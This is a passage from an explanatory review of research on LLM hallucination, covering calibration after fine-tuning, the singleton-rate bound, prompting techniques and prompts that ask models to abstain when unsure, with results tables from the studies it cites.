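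Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one about scaling. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty by reducing that confidence. To do so, it must predict its answer before it starts to write, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. They proved part of this account and partly supported the rest, including the assumption that pretraining finds all the easy improvements.

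### How later training changes calibration

OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, made before and after reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that rewards preferred answers. The probabilities the model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right before this training, but matched noticeably less well afterwards.

More recent models show the same change. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted the probabilities each model gave to the answer options into ten bands. The calibration error is the weighted average difference between the average probability in each band and the share of its options that were right, so 0 is perfect.

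| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Accuracy after | Calibration error before tuning | After | After, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

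The accuracy after tuning is for the chat format, which marks who is speaking and is how most people use these models. Tuning made every model more accurate but less well calibrated, and the format added a smaller amount of error. The models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when the format presented it as their own instead of the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be right improved calibration without retraining.

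Researchers disagree about whether the loss of calibration is a bad sign. Kalai and Vempala interpret the loss in the GPT-4 plots as a side effect of reducing hallucination, and the *Nature* paper states that models which do not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead argues that developers harm calibration by optimising for accuracy without measuring calibration, and that the resulting confident guesses promote hallucination.

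Part of the disagreement comes from using "calibration" in two senses. A model might correctly give 80 out of 100 birthdays, with full confidence, and decline to give the other 20. Its confidence then matches its accuracy. But if the training distribution gives a date for all 100 people, the model has a calibration gap of 20 points in the theorem's sense. That gap allows it to avoid errors. A model can therefore depart from the frequencies of its training text while its confidence still matches its accuracy.

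The experiments on fine-tuned models don't show this beneficial kind of gap. The multiple-choice tests had no "I don't know" option, so they could not measure whether tuning had made the models more likely to decline. They showed that tuning gave some wrong options too much probability. To explain this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research suggesting that the systems that score answers during fine-tuning tend to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right, and that training on people's preferences can concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that may be correct. The confident false names that Huang and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models are consistent with this. Poor calibration alone is therefore not evidence that a model hallucinates less.

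### Common facts and false citations

If the training text states every fact of some kind many times, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum on how often a model makes up such facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of countries' capitals, which models rarely get wrong. Albert Einstein's birthday also appears often enough for models to learn it.

Collecting more text doesn't necessarily bring the singleton rate to zero, because new documents mention new people. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections the share of items appearing only once stays about the same as the collection grows. They also mention that developers remove duplicates from their training text, which may turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

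False citations don't fit this pattern. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title usually appears on several web pages, CVs and reference lists. The singleton rate should be low, yet made-up references have been among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model of the facts. The training text may contain a title many times, but a network stores it less reliably than a database would. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may also lack the capacity to hold every title along with everything else it must learn. If so, letting the model consult a database could help, even if the database were built only from the training text.

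A poor model can cause errors even on simple material. A trigram model, an old type of language model, predicts each word from only the two words before it. In "She lost it and was completely out of", the word "She" is therefore too far back to affect whether the model continues with "her mind" or "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that if half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

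Modern models have had a similar weakness with letters, because they process tokens rather than individual letters. In 2025, OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one, so fixing the error took a better method and no additional facts.

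### How well the assumptions fit real text

Few facts are entirely arbitrary. A person's name may suggest a country, and a job title may suggest a decade. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern. They add that real facts overlap, and that documents containing several facts might make hallucination less likely than the theorem implies. Patterns like these could make the true minimum hallucination rate lower than the calculated one.

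False statements in the training text would have the opposite effect, since models can repeat them. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each subject as often as the training text discusses it. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors where it doesn't hold. People who ask about their neighbours will meet more gaps in the model's knowledge than the singleton rate suggests, but people who ask mostly about celebrities will meet fewer.

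The theorem also counts each response as either an error or not, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. This makes the floor harder to apply to long answers.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

The *Nature* paper cites one experimental test of the theorem, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), which controlled how many facts appeared only once in the training data. Its first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

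The original theorem subtracts the calibration gap, which grew along with the singleton rate, so it predicts less than 100% at the top of that range. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between models and data sets, so they used the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect and did not try to confirm the formula.

Miao and Kearns also widened the calibration gap on purpose by repeating some training examples. They fine-tuned T5-Small, an early and very small language model, on 10,000 invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The share of the model's biographies that were false fell by about 40%. They say the repetition concentrated probability on facts the model had learned well, so it generated uncertain ones less often.

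This reduction applied to biographies that the model wrote without a prompt. When the researchers asked it to complete a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly. Repetition also makes a model more likely to bring up the repeated facts, so developers would have to choose them carefully.

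The timing had opposite effects in different types of network. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. All four networks were tiny by current standards, and GPT-2 is the closest of them in design to today's chatbots. The experiments support the idea that errors depend on both missing facts and calibration, but a gain of 40% in T5-Small is weak evidence of what repetition would do for a large model. The review of the work was also not fully separate from the theory, since the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

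### Declining to answer

OpenAI's preprint states that hallucinations are inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining. As proof that a system can avoid them, it describes one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers. The system gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate.

On its website, OpenAI draws the same conclusion about language models, which can abstain when they are uncertain. It doesn't expect them to answer every question correctly, because some have no answer that anyone could determine. It adds that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while one with some knowledge has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

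Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to stop a model from making facts up, because the theorem already allows for them. A pretrained model learns how often writers decline to give a fact, and writers decline when they lack the information themselves. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth, so the text gives one. The model learns to give dates too, even for people whose dates it has never seen. It would have to decline when asked for facts it hasn't learned, and the training text doesn't show which facts those are.

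The database shows that a system can avoid errors, but not that a general chatbot can do so and remain useful. Suppose a model knows 80 out of 100 birthdays and has an imperfect sense of which ones. It might decline to answer for 18 of the 20 it doesn't know and eight that it does, leaving 72 right answers and two wrong ones. Declining more often could remove the last two errors, but would probably remove more right answers too. Later sections examine how well prompts and fine-tuning can teach models when to decline, and why tests that count only right answers discourage declining. They also discuss arguments, based on theorems from the theory of computation, that errors are inevitable for other reasons.

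### Whether sampling is to blame

Kalai and Vempala's theorem shows that, for some kinds of fact, the probability of error is large. A much simpler argument shows only that a model which samples its words must sometimes be wrong. The softmax function never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every false sentence has some chance of appearing. Kalai and Vempala accept this but point out that the chance may be tiny, in which case hallucinations would be rare. Top-k and top-p sampling can also remove unlikely tokens altogether.

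Removing the randomness would not remove those errors. Suppose again that a model has learned 80 out of 100 birthdays and has no information about the other 20. It gets about 19.95 of those 20 wrong on average, whether it samples a date for each or always picks the most probable one, because only tiny differences between nearly equal probabilities determine which date is most probable. Always picking the most probable date does break the theorem's calibration condition, because the model then gives one date every time where the training distribution has many.

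If the model declines all 20 questions, it makes no errors and still gives 80 right answers, compared with an average of 80.05 when it guesses. It can do this while sampling, as long as it puts nearly all its probability for those questions on "I don't know". The errors occur because the model never learned those dates and tends to give a date anyway, while sampling only determines which wrong date the user sees.

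## Prompting for more accurate answers

A better prompt can correct a wrong answer when the model has learned the fact but gives it too little probability in response to the original wording. If the model has no information about somebody's birthday, no wording of the question will make it recall the date.

### How a prompt changes the answer

A language model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over possible answers y for each prompt x, so rewording the prompt changes the distribution the model samples from.

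In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning users can switch on or off, to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then switched reasoning off again and added the facts from that list to the prompt, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model again gave the right name. When they added meaningless filler instead, it named another wrong king. The right name was in the model's weights, but the model produced it only after text about the earlier kings.

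Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a woman who never appeared in its training text. Telling it to act as a genealogist might change the format of the date or how readily it gives one, but the chance that the date is right stays at about 1 in 365. If the prompt mentions that she was born in June, the chance rises to 1 in 30, but only because the prompt supplied the month.

### Instructions to be accurate

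The simplest technique is to tell the model to be careful, which can make a large difference when the prompt contains a falsehood. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one invented medical detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 accepted the detail or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding one cautionary instruction reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

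The instruction probably worked by making the model more likely to question the detail, without needing to supply any medical facts. Setting the temperature to zero is less promising, because a model that accepts an invented detail in 65% of runs is probably making many of these errors systematically.

A complete test would measure both the acceptance rate and how often the instruction makes the model doubt genuine findings. A model that questioned every detail would have a perfect acceptance rate of 0%, but it would be useless to a doctor.

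False statements in prompts are a wider problem in medicine. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that used more than a million prompts and found that nine leading models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. Larger models in that study tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that models also went along with illogical requests about drugs even though they had the knowledge to object.

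### Expert roles, politeness and threats

Many guides to prompting recommend giving the model a role, such as "You are a lawyer". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on nine open models, all now old, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone, and some reduced it. Two Qwen models were insensitive to all 162 roles, while the role of ecologist lowered the accuracy of a Mistral model. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than other roles.

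Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy significantly. But this calculation requires knowing the right answers, and it overstates the possible gain, because even a program that guessed at random among four options would almost certainly be right at least once in 162 attempts. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing one at random.

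Tone can similarly change accuracy a lot on one question but very little on average. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA Diamond 100 times at temperature zero. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65%. Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by up to 60 percentage points, but the gains and losses balanced out across the whole set.

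In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and offers of payment on GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions. They again saw large swings on individual questions but found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question, so a user can't reliably exploit the swings.

### Worked examples and answer format

Few-shot prompting puts a few sample questions and their answers before the real question. The examples show the model what kind of reply to give, such as a surname alone or a year in four digits. They may also affect whether it answers at all, because if every sample answer is a confident date, the model is more likely to reply with another date.

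Solved examples about other subjects can show a model how to answer a question, but they don't contain the missing fact. Three solved questions about the kings of Norway wouldn't give it the name of the tenth king of Nepal. Related facts can be more useful. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues put facts from the model's own reasoning into the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model did considerably better than with filler of similar length. The facts came from the model's weights, so the prompt added no outside knowledge.

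Specifying the format of the answer can also raise scores. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is", GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse. Scores may fall after such a change partly because the grading software cannot read some of the replies, a problem that also affects research on rewording prompts.

### Step-by-step reasoning

*Chain-of-thought prompting* asks the model to work through a question before it answers. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports that five older open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, hallucinated at a rate of 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with step-by-step prompts. Some of that gap may come from asking a clearer question. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* also reports that step-by-step prompting reduced hallucination, though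 a non-trivial amount remained.

Many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the phrase "think step-by-step" still helps these models. The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and real Google searches from Natural Questions, without being given any documents. A second model extracted one answer from each reply, and software checked whether the extracted text contained an accepted answer.

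| Model | Question set | No reasoning | Default reasoning | Reasoning with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
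| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |

The phrase added 0.8 percentage points on average. Reasoning itself added 6.9 points across the three models that Ma and Hewitt also tested without it, though the smallest model gained less than one point.

Ma and Hewitt argue that developers have trained these models to reason well when solving mathematics problems but not when recalling facts. As evidence, they note that the phrase slightly lowered three models' mathematics scores. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, doesn't fit this explanation, because the phrase raised its mathematics score by 1.2 points and its scores on facts by no more than that.

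It may seem odd that reasoning helps with questions such as the year of an award, which have no steps to work through. The model first samples a chain of reasoning c and then an answer that depends on it, so the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(y | x, c).

Suppose a model lists a country's kings before naming the one asked about, and the list is correct 70% of the time. The model names the right king 90% of the time after a correct list and 20% of the time after an incorrect one, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. If it would be right 50% of the time without a list, then reasoning from a list helps on average but hurts when the list is wrong.

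Gekhman and colleagues found that only part of the benefit of reasoning came from its content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, the model kept most of the gain in first-answer accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, the share of first answers that were right was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates, the shares were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%.

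The researchers argue that repeating "Let me think." helps because each extra token gives the network another round of calculation before it must answer. The model might also have done better because its training favoured reasoning mode, so they tested a single "Let me think." in that mode. The repeated version still did better. Adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and on SimpleQA Verified, results declined beyond 2,048 tokens of filler.

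The content of the reasoning matters more when the model can answer many times. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one was right. By this measure, related facts accounted for most of the gain from reasoning. For one model, Qwen3-32B, reasoning nearly doubled the chance in some cases, so it can bring out facts the model would otherwise almost never state. But the improvement is smaller for a user who gets only one answer.

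Models give wrong answers more often when their reasoning contains false facts. Researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different chains for the same question and found that those with false facts still led to fewer right answers.

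### Drafting and checking

Another technique is to have the model check its own draft. In Chain-of-Verification, a method researchers at Meta published in 2023, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its claims, answers the questions and then revises the draft. If a draft states that a chemist won a prize in 1987, for instance, one question might be when she won it. In some versions, the model answers each question without seeing the draft, so that it can't copy the draft's mistakes.

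Checking a draft by asking the model about a fact separately works only if the model is more likely to recall the fact that way. If it has learned the wrong year for an event, it will probably give the same year both times. The check can also introduce errors if the draft was right and the second answer is wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues used many samples per question to estimate how much more accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash could be if it kept only reasoning that met certain conditions.

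| Reasoning kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning that recalls facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning that recalls only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The gain is only about three percentage points on each set, even though the checker could search the web. A model that checked the same reasoning from memory would probably gain less.

### Sensitivity to wording

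A language model can score differently on two prompts with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of this effect. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's format could shift scores by up to 76 percentage points. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% on its worst prompt, about 45 points lower than on its best. It scored higher on average than a version a tenth of its size, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts.

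Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation in accuracy between prompts comes from the way researchers score answers. Grading software may look for an exact phrase, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options without checking its written reply. A new prompt can change the form of a correct answer enough for the software to count it as wrong.

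The researchers gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts for each of six sets of questions. On school science questions, Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt under the older scoring method. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 28 percentage points. It fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether each reply matched the right answer in meaning.

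Judging models have a similar weakness. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the judging instructions often made their verdicts inconsistent. Hua and colleagues therefore had people grade a sample as well. GPT-4.1-mini's answers to all 12 prompts were either all right or all wrong for 88% of 50 SimpleQA questions, so rewording changed the result on about six. The 88% measures consistency, not accuracy, because it includes questions the model got wrong every time. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2's answers were all right or all wrong for only 52% of the sampled questions.

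These results are compatible with the swings of up to 60 points that Meincke and colleagues observed. If a new wording raises accuracy from 20% to 80% on one question and lowers it from 80% to 20% on another, the average doesn't change. A stable average is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing between models, but it doesn't help a user who asks only one of those questions.

According to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), it is still unclear why prompts with the same meaning can lead to completely different outputs. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes earlier findings that even strong models do much worse with the worst wordings of a prompt, which are often hard to predict.

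A prompt that improves one model's accuracy may not help another, because models differ in their weights and training, and the same words change their probabilities differently. "Think step-by-step" added 1.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B on Natural Questions but only 0.2 for the smallest model in the test. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording a prompt could change which model ranked higher. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore give it an unfair advantage in a comparison. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* reports that the benefits of several well-known techniques generally did not replicate across seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

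### Does prompt technique still matter?

Some people argue that prompting techniques no longer matter because current models understand ordinary requests so well. The evidence mostly supports this for general-purpose phrases. Assigning the model an expert role gave no reliable gain even on older models, politeness made no difference on average, and "think step-by-step" added about one point for GPT-5.2. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affects overall results more than the choice of prompting strategy.

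Evidence also suggests that specific instructions can still matter a great deal. GPT-5 accepted invented medical details more often than GPT-4o did, but one instruction prevented most of those errors. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested hundreds of thousands of prompt variations on five models and 120 tasks, and found that certain types of rewording, such as using different word forms, brought significant gains for many models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* argues that skill in writing prompts affects how much people gain from AI, as skill in building spreadsheets did in the early years of personal computers, but it doesn't test factual accuracy.

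These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the prompts differ in what they add. Telling a model to look for false details gives it a task that it often doesn't do otherwise, while telling it that it is an expert adds neither a task nor information about the question. Instructions about when to decline, which the next section covers, may also add such a task.

None of these experiments used the newest models of late 2026, so the size of each effect may have changed. Developers who rely on an instruction can measure its effect by running the same questions several times with and without it, and repeating the test whenever they change models. Reading some of the replies also helps, since a higher score may only mean that the answers were easier for the grading software to recognise.

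## Prompting the model to decline when it is unsure

A prompt can also tell a model when not to answer. The instruction adds no facts, but it can replace a wrong guess with "I don't know". It can also replace right answers, so its value depends on which answers it removes.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance q of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). The table shows the average score from answering, q − (1 − q)L, at three penalties. C. K. Chow published a similar rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

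| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average score at q = 60% | At q = 80% | At q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Tests that penalise errors have usually applied the penalty after the model answered, so the model couldn't take it into account. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the prompt, and call a question presented this way an *open rubric*. They mostly express the penalty as a reward for abstaining. At L = 3, for example, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. This is equivalent to the penalty on a different scale, and Kalai and colleagues consider it easier to understand.

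To obey the rule, a model needs an estimate of its own chance of being right. If it puts that chance at 90% on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, then at L = 3 it will answer them all and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Moon (2026) adds, in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, that abstaining must be an available reply and that the model must actually compare its estimate with the threshold. An instruction that only offers "I don't know" meets the first of these two conditions but not the second. A model that declines more often after such an instruction may therefore be reacting to the offer rather than to its chance of being right.

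### The *Nature* case study

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA so that an ideal model would decline questions it wasn't confident about, but developers often report only accuracy. Each model answered the questions with no mention of scoring, and again with a stated penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. At a penalty of 0, the prompt told the model never to abstain. The models ran at default settings, so the results are not a controlled comparison between companies.

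The researchers also tried a simple mitigation in which the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The user gets the first answer if they are and "I don't know" if they aren't. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score at L = 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to always answer | Score at L = 1, penalty stated |
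|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with mitigation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with mitigation | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with mitigation | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with mitigation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the mitigation raised their scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26. The stated penalty helped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 less, raising their scores by 0.03 and 0.07.

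At L = 1 the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers follows from the first two columns. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5 was right on 49% of questions and wrong on 44%. The mitigation lowered these to 42% and 14%, a drop of 7 points in right answers and 30 in wrong ones. The corresponding drops were 13 and 32 points for Grok 4, 10 and 19 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 3 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.5. Few users would object to this change in GPT-5, but all four models would fall on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the prompt stated the scoring, the mitigation improved every model's score at every penalty, including 0.

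Checking two answers for agreement, with no stated penalty for errors, did better than stating the penalty alone for GPT-5 (0.28 against 0.18) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.52 against 0.46), and about equally well for the other two models. But the check requires two answers and a judgement for every question, and it can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, which is worse than declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt had told the model to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues report that the models declined more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one. Even so, they didn't decline nearly often enough.

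A smaller comparison shows that some models can respond strongly to a stated rule. When the prompt did not mention scoring or guessing, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When instructed to always answer, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction raised the share of questions answered by about 62 percentage points, of which 6 were right and 56 wrong, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. The older o4-mini, which hardly ever declined, stayed at about 20% accuracy under both prompts. It was more accurate than GPT-5-mini under the first prompt and less accurate under the second.

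### Larger penalties, much the same behaviour

In other experiments, models responded less to stated stakes, or not at all. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and GPQA (science). Each prompt included a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, the option to decline, and an instruction to maximise the expected score. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. With a penalty of 100, a model that is right on 90% of questions and wrong on 10% loses an average of 9.1 points per question. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner did no better than the rest.

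Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over no answer, and they propose changing the training, which a later section covers. Their conclusion is too broad, since one instruction changed GPT-5-mini's abstention rate by more than 60 percentage points. The type of question may explain part of the difference between these results. A mathematics problem gives the model something to work out, which may leave it more confident than a question about an obscure award does.

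Moon's November 2026 study separates the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The first prompt used the wording from the *Nature* study with a threshold of 75%, and the models declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

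The threshold had almost no effect, so a strict threshold doesn't explain the high abstention rate. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models decline *less* often, by 5.5 points. Some versions also contradicted themselves on up to 40% of the questions, for example by declining at a low threshold and answering the same question at a higher one. When forced to answer, the models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so by declining 91% they withheld most of their right answers.

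One possible explanation is that small models can't tell how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this with a prompt that gave the model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two percentages. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Knowing how likely they were to be right would not have helped these models much, because they failed to use that probability even when the prompt stated it.

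Larger models follow the stated threshold more closely, but still not exactly. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models declined more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o still declined to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The four models in the *Nature* study made the opposite error, answering too many questions at high thresholds.

### I-CALM

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to state its confidence in its answer as a number. The prompt also includes payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know") and five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

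In the experiment, the model first answers or declines. If it declines, a second prompt asks for its best guess, to show whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many on obscure subjects. It compared I-CALM with a prompt that simply told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The table converts the results into shares of all questions, except in the last column, which gives the share of a model's right answers that it withheld.

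| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | question only | 45% | 52% | 3% | 1% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% | 53% |
| | I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | question only | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 48% | 23% | 30% | 16% |
| | I-CALM | 48% | 23% | 29% | 12% |
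| Llama 3 8B | question only | 31% | 66% | 4% | 0% |
| | "I don't know" if uncertain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| | I-CALM | 22% | 23% | 55% | 20% |

The plain instruction had a different effect on each model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite halved its errors and kept most of its right answers, GPT-5 mini lost half of its right answers, and Llama 3 8B stopped answering almost entirely. I-CALM's effect varied less, with the models withholding between 12% and 20% of their right answers. Zong and colleagues repeated the test with several models on three sets of questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones better than versions of it with fewer components.

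With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Removing the principles also made it answer more questions, but the increase was smaller. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25%, which suggests that stating a number kept it from declining indiscriminately. For GPT-5 mini, software could choose which answers to withhold slightly better than the prompt did. When the researchers ranked its answers by stated confidence and kept the top 56%, 32% of them were wrong.

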